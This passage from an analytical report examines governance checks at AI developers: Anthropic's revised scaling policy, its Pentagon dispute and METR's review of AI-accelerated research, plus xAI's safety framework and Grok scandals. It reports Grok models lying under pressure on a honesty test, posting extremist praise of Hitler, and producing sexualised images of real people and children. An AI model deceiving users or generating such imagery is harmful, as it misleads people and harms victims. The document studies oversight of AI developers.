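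Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with its rivals and one of them is careless. Anthropic considers this case likely, and it is the one in which a pause would have the greatest downside. Anthropic withdrew the commitment in anticipation of a situation it feared, which it admitted in February "has not yet arisen".

The collective-action argument is a good one, and Fried and Reiter make much the same point about safety-minded boards. But it was equally good in 2023, when Anthropic already had several competitors. Earlier versions of the policy warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but many people took the promise to be unconditional. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that people had relied on the old promises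 when making important decisions.

It may be too strong to say that Anthropic broke its promise to stop, because it changed the text openly and nobody has shown that it was violating the old version at the time. Its position resembles Google's when Google revised its AI Principles. But such a promise is useful mainly because it applies when stopping has become unattractive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that moment approached. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research.

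### Who had to approve the changes

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can therefore object to a revision but can't veto it. Amodei also sits on the board that votes on the changes he proposes.

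When Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause, the directors chosen by the trust apparently did not yet have a majority on the board. They had one for a few weeks that spring, and version 3.2 of the policy took effect during that time. It gave the trustees regular briefings, approval over the choice of outside reviewers, and the right to demand an outside review. The timing may be a coincidence. Anthropic hasn't published the board's votes or the trustees' advice on any version.

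Version 3.4 gives the trustees a veto in one case. Normally the chief executive and the officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and tell the board and the trust afterwards. But if a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. The officer interprets the policy, so a manager would probably decide whether this exception applied.

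### The Pentagon's demand

In talks after signing its Pentagon contract in July 2025, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Google accepted similar terms in April.

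Amodei refused to back down. President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, responded in February by calling the company a danger to national security and labelling it a supply-chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

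Losing the contract cost Anthropic at most $200 million, about 1.2% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter of 2026, when the company's sales grew by 45% in three months. The ban on contractors may have cost more, because many large American companies do some work for the Pentagon, but outsiders cannot easily separate that loss from the rest of Anthropic's business. Anthropic could not know in February how far the government would go, so it accepted a risk larger than the loss it can count today.

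The Pentagon had issued two designations against Anthropic under separate legal powers, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In late August a federal judge in California struck down one as unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". The restrictions therefore continued, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

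By then, Anthropic had held its position for seven months, which is better evidence of a commitment surviving pressure than anything Google or Microsoft has shown. Unusually, the pressure came from the state, which punished the company for its caution. People who want outside regulation generally expect the state to be more cautious than the company.

### Governance or the founders' choice

The RSP covers catastrophic risks and leaves other misuse to separate rules, so it did not require the refusal. Amodei made the decision and defended it in public, and nothing on the public record suggests that the board or the trustees ordered it.

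Anthropic's structure may still have helped him, since its status as a public benefit corporation protected the choice and its largest investors could not vote to remove him. But the structure did not require him to refuse. OpenAI, whose structure is at least as strong on paper, signed with the Pentagon, and Google's managers signed despite staff protests. These decisions match what the companies' leaders wanted much more closely than they match the formal rules.

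Amodei also had business reasons to refuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Anthropic competes for a few thousand researchers, so a reputation for keeping its limits is valuable, and it could have lost some of those researchers by giving in.

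So the founders probably decided to refuse, with the structure making it easier for them. The refusal is good evidence about their character and priorities in 2026, but it did not test whether anyone could restrain them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic because AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and focusing on beating each other, and urged other employees to reconsider their work.

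He told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). This makes him a more credible witness, because he gave up money by leaving then and no longer gains if Anthropic's value rises.

A commentator in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples, and had not named any leader who ignored a warning. The criticism is fair if the question is whether Anthropic broke its rules, since Coxon identified no broken rule. But Coxon objected to the race itself, which Anthropic had cited in February as its reason for dropping the promise to pause.

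Some colleagues who stayed at Anthropic expressed concern in their replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising advanced models, said that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

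The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* interprets this as a trap in which everyone involved seems to believe in the danger, but nobody thinks they can stop alone. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, had already signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

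Hubinger and Marks could say such things while still employed at Anthropic. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. DeepMind had a clause barring Sofia Liguori from ever criticising it.

### The August risk report and METR

Version 3.0 introduced regular risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. The reports must cover whether AI has begun to speed up AI research dramatically. Anthropic treats such a speedup as an early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them.

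The threshold is met when the pace of progress doubles, automated research is plausibly one of the reasons, and the doubling seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes the methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, a single year would bring two such gains, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This is a stricter test than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

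Anthropic revised this definition on 8 July 2026, one week before the August report's assessment date. Under the revision, the threshold does not count as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI has made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. As with ASL-3, the company adjusted a standard about a week before applying it. An innocent explanation is that people notice the faults in a definition when they try to use it, and Anthropic says this one has been difficult to pin down.

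In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two but thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

The difference became known because Anthropic had let in METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On 5 November METR published two documents.

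In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. This is less than two, so the public statement was literally true, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the threshold was some way off. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. The public report was misleading in emphasis, but METR did not accuse Anthropic of inventing anything.

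The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

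Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". The reason is plausible, since publishing ways to speed up research would make the AI race worse, but a company protecting its trade secrets would say the same. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, so readers know what the evaluators think but cannot check much of it.

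### Meeting the threshold

Anthropic amended its prospectus on 10 November, five days after METR's reviews and nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The company wrote that it had determined "that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on its observations of current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

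Securities law may be part of the reason for the disclosure, since companies selling shares can be sued for leaving out an important risk. The disclosure could also help the company. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), which covered an earlier version of the filing, mentions the sceptical view that a company that says it is on the verge of self-improving AI is also advertising itself to investors.

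Anthropic did not pause, and its policy did not require it to. What the threshold calls for is a list of projects:

- ambitious research on security against the world's best-equipped attackers
- complete records of important AI development work, which AI systems search for threats from staff or from other AI systems
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and motives
- an internal team that finds more ways round the safeguards than outside bounty hunters do
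- risk reports on all of this, with outside review

Anthropic had already launched the security research by April and finished the work on finding weaknesses on 6 October, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. After the determination it said it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. It was also considering a change to the RSP to keep people in control of developing its most advanced models, but version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December.

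The finding might have had greater consequences under the 2025 policy. That version also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and it required stronger safeguards before Anthropic could deploy a model that crossed it. The comparison is inexact, because Anthropic based its November finding on models it had not yet built and did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. It is also unclear whether the remaining promises to delay, or the compulsory outside review of redacted reports, now apply, because both depend on a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has said only that it expects one.

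The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself (Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026)). The company's October prospectus gives the criticism some support. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that recursive self-improvement is central to Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

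### Promises to disclose and promises to slow down

Anthropic has kept its promises about disclosure fairly well, even when the results were unflattering. In its August report, it admitted that it had missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), and it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because the company was revealing a good deal that it did not have to. Outside review also seems to have had some effect before November. When METR (2026) reviewed the previous report in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed.

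The classifier gap also counts against Anthropic because the company had promised to maintain those protections and, for eleven months, did not fully do so. No one decided to break the promise. This kind of failure can happen even when a company's leaders have good intentions, but regular audits might prevent it.

The promises to slow down have held up less well. Anthropic dropped the general one before it could apply, and the two that replaced it depend on facts about competitors that the company admits it will often be unable to establish. Anthropic has accepted losses for its principles, as it did in the Pentagon dispute, and Amodei writes that it has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead at many points. But in that dispute it gave up a customer and remained free to build more capable models as fast as before. Since the February revision, there has been no public case of it holding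 back its research because a written rule required it.

Amodei now wants the law to do part of what the RSP no longer does. His November essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, place evaluators inside the companies, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he thinks companies can build AI safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he writes. Anthropic's own leaders would decide when that point had come. In its October roadmap, the company promises a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

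## xAI and other developers with no independent check

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic all had internal checks, so judging what difference those checks made requires a comparison with a company that had almost none. Among the leading developers, Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is the closest to that description. Musk was its only director. For about fourteen months the company also had a legal duty to consider the public, but it then dropped that duty without an announcement.

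### A benefit corporation for fourteen months

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. He believed big technology companies were putting profit ahead of safety, according to Fan and Nguyen. His personal money manager was the company's secretary. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, advised the staff but had no vote.

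Citing Nevada records, CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up its status as a benefit corporation by 9 May 2024. Musk was then suing OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its founding purpose. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who had studied xAI's structure, were still calling it a benefit corporation in spring 2025, so customers and employees had little chance of noticing the change.

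xAI gave no public reason. Later in May 2024 it announced that it had raised $6 billion, and the new investors may have preferred an ordinary company. But Anthropic has raised far more as a public benefit corporation, so the form does not seem to put investors off much.

### Who can enforce the duty

The duty would probably not have restrained xAI much even if the company had kept it. The table compares Nevada's rules (Nevada Revised Statutes, *Benefit Corporations*, 2026) with Delaware's (Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*).

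| | Nevada | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A general benefit to society and the environment, plus any specific ones the company chooses | One or more specific benefits that the company chooses |
| Directors' duty | Consider shareholders, staff, customers, the community and the environment | Balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the chosen benefit |
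| Reporting | Every year, to shareholders and on the company's website, using an outside standard | Every two years, to stockholders |
| Who can sue | The company, a director, a holder of 2% of a class or series of shares, a holder of 5% of a parent company, or anyone the company's articles authorise | Stockholders who together own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less |
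| Ending the status | Two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares | The ordinary vote for changing a charter |

Nevada, like Delaware, does not let members of the public sue a company for failing to create the benefit it promised. It also rules out damages for that failure, so a shareholder who won would get little more than legal costs and perhaps a court order. Musk was xAI's only director, so large investors were the most likely to sue. If xAI had kept its benefit corporation status, an investor in the $6 billion round would have needed about $120 million of those shares to do so.

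Delaware sets a much lower ownership threshold for investors to sue over a company's mission if the company is listed on a stock exchange. At the price of Anthropic's share sale, the $2 million threshold equaled about 24,000 shares, so going public made it far easier for Anthropic's investors to bring such a case.

Such a case may be hard to win. On 29 July 2026 a Delaware court ruled for the first time on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors. A private company had raised money from two existing investors on terms that could increase their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders complained that the directors had not looked properly for a better deal. The judge, Nathan Cook, dismissed the claims. The statute protects directors whose decision is informed, free of conflicts and not so bad that nobody of sound judgement would approve it.

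*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), by Simmerman, who also helped design Anthropic's trust, Greecher and colleagues, concludes that the boards of these companies should have "significant protection and flexibility". That flexibility helps boards that neglect safety as well as boards that put it first. But the judge also said that when directors sell control of a public benefit corporation, they can't simply aim for the best price. A board could therefore turn down a high bid from a buyer it considered reckless.

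### The safety framework

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish policies on severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). xAI was one of them. Its draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. xAI then missed its own deadline of 10 May for a final version (Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). In July it released Grok 4, its most capable model, with no safety report (Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

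In its framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", but set one clear limit. It would deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will say things it believes to be false. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks by itself. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

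AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the MASK test "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". If that is right, xAI set a lenient limit on a test with little relevance to that risk and still made an exception within days.

Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Two days before the law took effect, xAI (2025) issued a revised framework and said that it complied. xAI (2026) replaced that version in June. Gallagher reports that Anthropic instead wrote a separate, much thinner document for legal purposes and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. California can therefore enforce xAI's main safety policy but not Anthropic's stricter one.

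### Extremist posts in 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without permission and bypassed the company's code review. It promised to publish the instructions, require a second review of any change and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

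Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, apologised, and this time blamed an update, live for sixteen hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. The update's faulty instructions had told Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. Musk had complained publicly that Grok deferred too much to mainstream news sources, so staff had some reason to think he wanted a blunter chatbot.

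xAI corrected both faults within days, once users had drawn attention to them. But the new review process either missed the July instructions or approved them. The commercial consequences were small. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, but xAI launched Grok 4 the next day, and the Pentagon announced its contract with the company less than a week after the Hitler posts.

### Sexualised images of real people

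X added Grok's image editor to its social network in late 2025. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how a stranger could take a photo from somebody's post, turn it into a sexualised picture and circulate it on the same platform. In under two weeks, Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children, according to a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX* (2026) reports that almost 30% of the images of children that the group found were still on X a week or more after someone had flagged them.

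xAI's safety staff had become thinner by then. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who led safety-related work had left in the preceding weeks, and that Musk had resisted stronger restrictions on Grok. A former employee told The Verge the next month that safety was a dead department at xAI. Both reports relied on anonymous sources for what happened inside the company. New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users had warned xAI repeatedly, although its press release doesn't say when, as Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out. If those warnings came before the launch, xAI did have people looking for harm, but nobody with the power to act on what they found.

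On 9 January the company limited image features on X to paying users, so fewer people could make such pictures, but paying users still could. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January California announced its own investigation, and X said it would stop all users from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Musk wrote that day that Grok should still allow some nudity of imaginary adults, as in R-rated films.

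State officials wanted xAI to verify its new restrictions. California demanded that the company confirm within five days the steps it was taking (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). A group of 35 attorneys general wanted proof that the measures worked and would last (KRMG, *OK AG, along with 34 others, sign letter*, 2026). They also asked xAI to let X users decide whether Grok could edit their pictures (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*).

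The company blames its users for the sexualized images. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company called such images "abhorrent" and said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Users did ask for the images, and no filter stops every determined person, but Virginia, which sued in November along with Oregon, alleges that the company removed standard safeguards and promoted a "spicy mode" to attract customers. In December, New Mexico sued Musk personally as well as his companies (MadRobot, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images*, 2026). It is asking for the same penalty per violation that it won against Meta. No court has ruled on the states' claims.

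### What made xAI change course

Nothing on the public record suggests that a director, committee or review team at xAI stopped any of these products. Users' complaints were enough to end the extremist posts, which embarrassed the company and earned it nothing. xAI responded differently to the image editor because the feature attracted customers. It first limited the feature to paying users, and restricted it for everyone only after two countries had blocked Grok and others were investigating. The timing suggests that government pressure led to the general restriction, though advertisers and app stores may have applied pressure in private.

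Customers had less effect. The Pentagon made xAI's models available to its staff in August 2026, seven months after the scandal.

Two mergers also changed who could restrain the company. In March 2025 xAI bought X, which put the Grok chatbot and the network that distributed its images under one owner. An independent X might have blocked those images to protect its users. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence.

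SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to tell investors about the risks it had acquired. It warned that inquiries into Grok's images could lead to a loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past" (The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026)). It had also reserved more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to an AI-generated summary, OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026).

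Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, and in March Musk wrote that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". One investor group complained that SpaceX had left this remark out of its IPO filing (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*). Public shareholders can at least raise such concerns, but nobody outside xAI had much standing to do so when Musk was its sole director. Shareholders care mainly about the value of their shares, though, and consider harm to Grok's victims only when it costs the company money.

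xAI also resists some outside rules. It is challenging a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI has appealed, according to Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

### Inflection and the companies founded after OpenAI's crisis

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection AI in 2022 to build a friendly chatbot called Pi. The company kept its status as a public benefit corporation, but in March 2024 Suleyman, Simonyan and most of its roughly 70 employees moved to Microsoft, where Hoffman was a director. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors.

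Inflection's staff left for Microsoft, as OpenAI's staff had threatened to do four months earlier. Inflection kept its public purpose in its charter but now sold software to businesses. Directors' duties could not prevent the departures, because those duties do not bind employees who resign. Inflection had been struggling to find a business that could pay for its computing, so it would be unfair to call the deal an escape from the company's mission. Britain's competition regulator reviewed the hiring as a merger and cleared it, but its concern was competition, so it had no reason to examine what happened to the public benefit.

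Two people at the centre of OpenAI's crisis later founded their own companies. Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, promising to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman as chief executive, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Fried and Reiter note that neither company adopted a body that could overrule investors, according to Gioino's (2026) summary of their paper in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

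These developers may have learned from OpenAI in 2023 that an independent board can backfire. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed and the people most worried about safety left. Or the founders may have preferred to keep control. The Financial Times reported that Murati's vote on her company's board outweighs all the other directors' votes combined. This protects her from investors who want faster products, but it also means the other directors can't overrule her.

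METR's list of the twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025 included xAI but not Inflection, Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines. Whether a company has published a policy is evidently a poor guide to how much its founders care about safety.

### How xAI compares with companies that kept a check

xAI was not obviously slower than its competitors to correct harm once it had occurred. At xAI, Microsoft and Meta, people outside the company forced the changes. Microsoft changed its image generator only after CNBC reported an engineer's complaints, and Meta changed its chatbot rules only after Reuters asked about them.

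The companies differed more clearly in what they were willing to release. Microsoft's AI division tightened a child-safety filter even though it blocked some harmless pictures, whereas xAI gave every X user a tool that would produce images of strangers undressed. A reviewer with the power to delay xAI's launch could have found the problem within a few hours.

Still, nobody can say how much of this difference comes from the lack of a check. Musk wanted a less restricted chatbot, and he could have overruled or dismissed any reviewer he appointed. xAI was also younger and smaller than its rivals and was trying to catch up. Grok replies in public on X, so its mistakes spread further and outsiders see them at once, while Meta's chatbots talked to teenagers in private. Some of xAI's bad record may therefore be a selection effect.

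The gap is also narrower for written promises than for products. In February 2026 OpenAI classified a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as highly capable in cybersecurity, which according to Gallagher should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI said the wording of its policy was ambiguous. The same month Google released an update to its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any material improvement. When the Midas Project asked about them, Google first cited its evaluations of the older model, and later said it had carried out more.

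## What the cases share, where they differ and why

The table puts the same five questions to OpenAI's board and to the checks at the other companies.

| Check | What it could compel | Who could override it | Costly test? | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Dismissal of the chief executive | Nobody legally; staff and Microsoft in practice | Yes | Defeated in five days | Good; motives disputed |
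| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Nothing | Google's managers | No | Removed before it met | Good |
| DeepMind Health panel, 2016–18 | Disclosure, but no changes | DeepMind and Alphabet | No | Improved practice; removed in a reorganisation | Good: published reports |
| DeepMind's ethics board, from 2014 | On paper, control of AGI | Google in practice | No | Lapsed after one known meeting | Weak: anonymous sources |
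| DeepMind's proposed board, 2016–21 | Most company decisions | Google, whose consent it needed | No; never existed | Refused | Fair: two journalists |
| Google staff protest, 2018 | Nothing | Google's managers | Yes | Upheld: Maven not renewed | Good |
| Google's Ethical AI team, 2020–21 | Nothing | Google's managers | Yes, a small one | Defeated; both leaders gone | Good on events, poor on motives |
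| Google's weapons pledge, 2018–25 | Refusal of weapons work | Google's managers | Perhaps, over JEDI | Loosened | Good |
| Google staff protest, 2026 | Nothing | Google's managers | Yes | Defeated | Good |
| Microsoft's ethics and society team | Nothing | Microsoft's managers | Unclear | Removed; work partly relocated | Good for 2022, thin for 2023 |
| Microsoft's product reviews | Fixes before launch | Probably senior executives | Small ones only | Upheld on small points | Microsoft's own reports |
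| Meta's two responsible-AI teams | Nothing | Meta's managers | None known | Removed; staff relocated | Fair: press reports |
| Meta's privacy reviews | Delay of a product | Managers, within a federal order | Yes | Upheld, but largely automated | Good: order and leaked documents |
| Meta's approval of chatbot rules | Probably changes to the rules | Meta's managers | None known | Reviewers approved harmful rules | Good: Meta confirmed the document |
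| Anthropic's trust | Choice of four of seven directors | Founders and employees together | No | Not yet used against managers | Mixed: trust agreement unpublished |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | A halt in training | The board | No; withdrawn first | Loosened | Good: published texts |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Refusal of a customer's terms | Anthropic's managers | Yes | Upheld | Good: court rulings |
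| xAI's benefit corporation status | Consideration of the public | Musk and other shareholders | None known | Removed without announcement | Good: state records |
| xAI's honesty limit, 2025 | No release of a model that lied too often | xAI's managers | Yes, a small one | Defeated within days | Fair |
| Inflection's public purpose | Directors' attention to it | Staff, by leaving | Yes | Bypassed | Fair: press reports |

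In eight of the twenty cases, following the check clearly meant that the company would lose something it wanted, and the check held in three of them. Google's staff stopped the renewal of the Maven contract, Meta kept its privacy reviews while closing teams it had set up voluntarily, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. No internal body overruled managers who were determined to go ahead in any of the three. The Maven protesters could resign and the contract was small, a federal order protected Meta's reviews, and Anthropic's managers wanted to refuse.

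A check's formal power did not reliably predict whether it lasted. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive, but he returned within days of their using it. The Google employees who protested against Project Maven had no power to compel the company, yet within three months it decided not to renew the contract. In most of the other cases, the company's managers or owner could set the check aside on their own.

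Companies usually loosened their written promises before those promises were tested. Google dropped its weapons pledge 14 months before it signed the classified agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause nine months before it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Both did so openly and gave reasons, so neither had to break the earlier promise in public. xAI, by contrast, kept its rule and made an exception to it.

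### Defeated or never used

"Failed" is too broad a word for most of these outcomes. OpenAI's directors, the Ethical AI team and the Google staff who protested in 2026 all tried to restrain their companies and lost. Nobody had to overrule Google's advisory council, which never met, or DeepMind's ethics board, which seems to have stopped meeting long before there was any AGI for it to control.

The cases also called for different remedies. Gebru and Mitchell might have kept their jobs with the protection from dismissal that Meta's compliance officers have. DeepMind's ethics board needed someone with a duty to call its meetings, and protection from dismissal would not have helped it. The safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI, and reportedly bypassed, needed a technical or contractual barrier to releasing a model before the board had voted.

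Meta's chatbot rules fit neither description, because nobody defeated the reviewers or left them idle. They approved the rules.

Microsoft's closure of its ethics and society team is also hard to classify. It removed a possible source of resistance, but there is no record of the team trying to stop a product and being overruled.

### Profit and the people a company cannot replace

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the phrase "amoral drift" for the way companies with many shareholders lose their social commitments. Suppose a company could earn more by polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $110 for shares that trade at $100. A shareholder with a few hundred of the company's hundred million shares may dislike pollution, but her decision will hardly affect whether the bid succeeds, so she may as well take the extra $10 a share. If enough shareholders reason this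 way, the bidder wins. Directors who foresee such a bid may have the company start polluting first, to raise the share price and keep control.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies when *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* appeared in 2025, with no crowd of small shareholders for a bidder to approach. The chapter therefore moves the source of the pressure to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold a large stake in future profits. They want what shareholders want, but they can also stop the company from working. (Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, but its founders' special voting rights would make a hostile bid very difficult.)

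The argument depends on how start-ups pay people. An employee who earns only a salary usually prefers a stable company, because she could lose her job if a gamble fails and would gain little if it succeeds. A supplier who is owed money usually does too. But young companies rarely have enough cash for scarce researchers and computing power, and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so they pay partly in shares. Employees and suppliers who hold shares can gain enormously if a gamble succeeds.

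In November 2023, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy OpenAI employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. Some months earlier, Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. The staff and Microsoft therefore had a reason to oppose the board and the means to defeat it.

If the theory is right, legal protection from shareholders should do little for a company's mission, and checks should be weakest where staff and suppliers have the most to lose. Inflection, which lost most of its staff to Microsoft, partly fits the theory, though it might have lost them anyway. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause fits the general idea of drift, but nothing on the public record suggests that its employees or suppliers demanded the change.

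Google's employees fit the theory less well. Many of them own shares, yet about 4,000 opposed Maven, and hundreds signed the letter against the classified agreement in 2026. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. These people pushed for more restraint at some risk to their careers or savings.

The size of the threat may explain part of the difference. Losing a $9 million contract would barely have moved Google's share price, so employees could oppose it with almost no risk to their savings. OpenAI's staff could have lost the full value of their shares. A narrower version of the theory, that staff oppose a check when it threatens the value of the whole company, fits both cases. If it is right, a board that tried to stop a company's main product would probably face opposition from staff.

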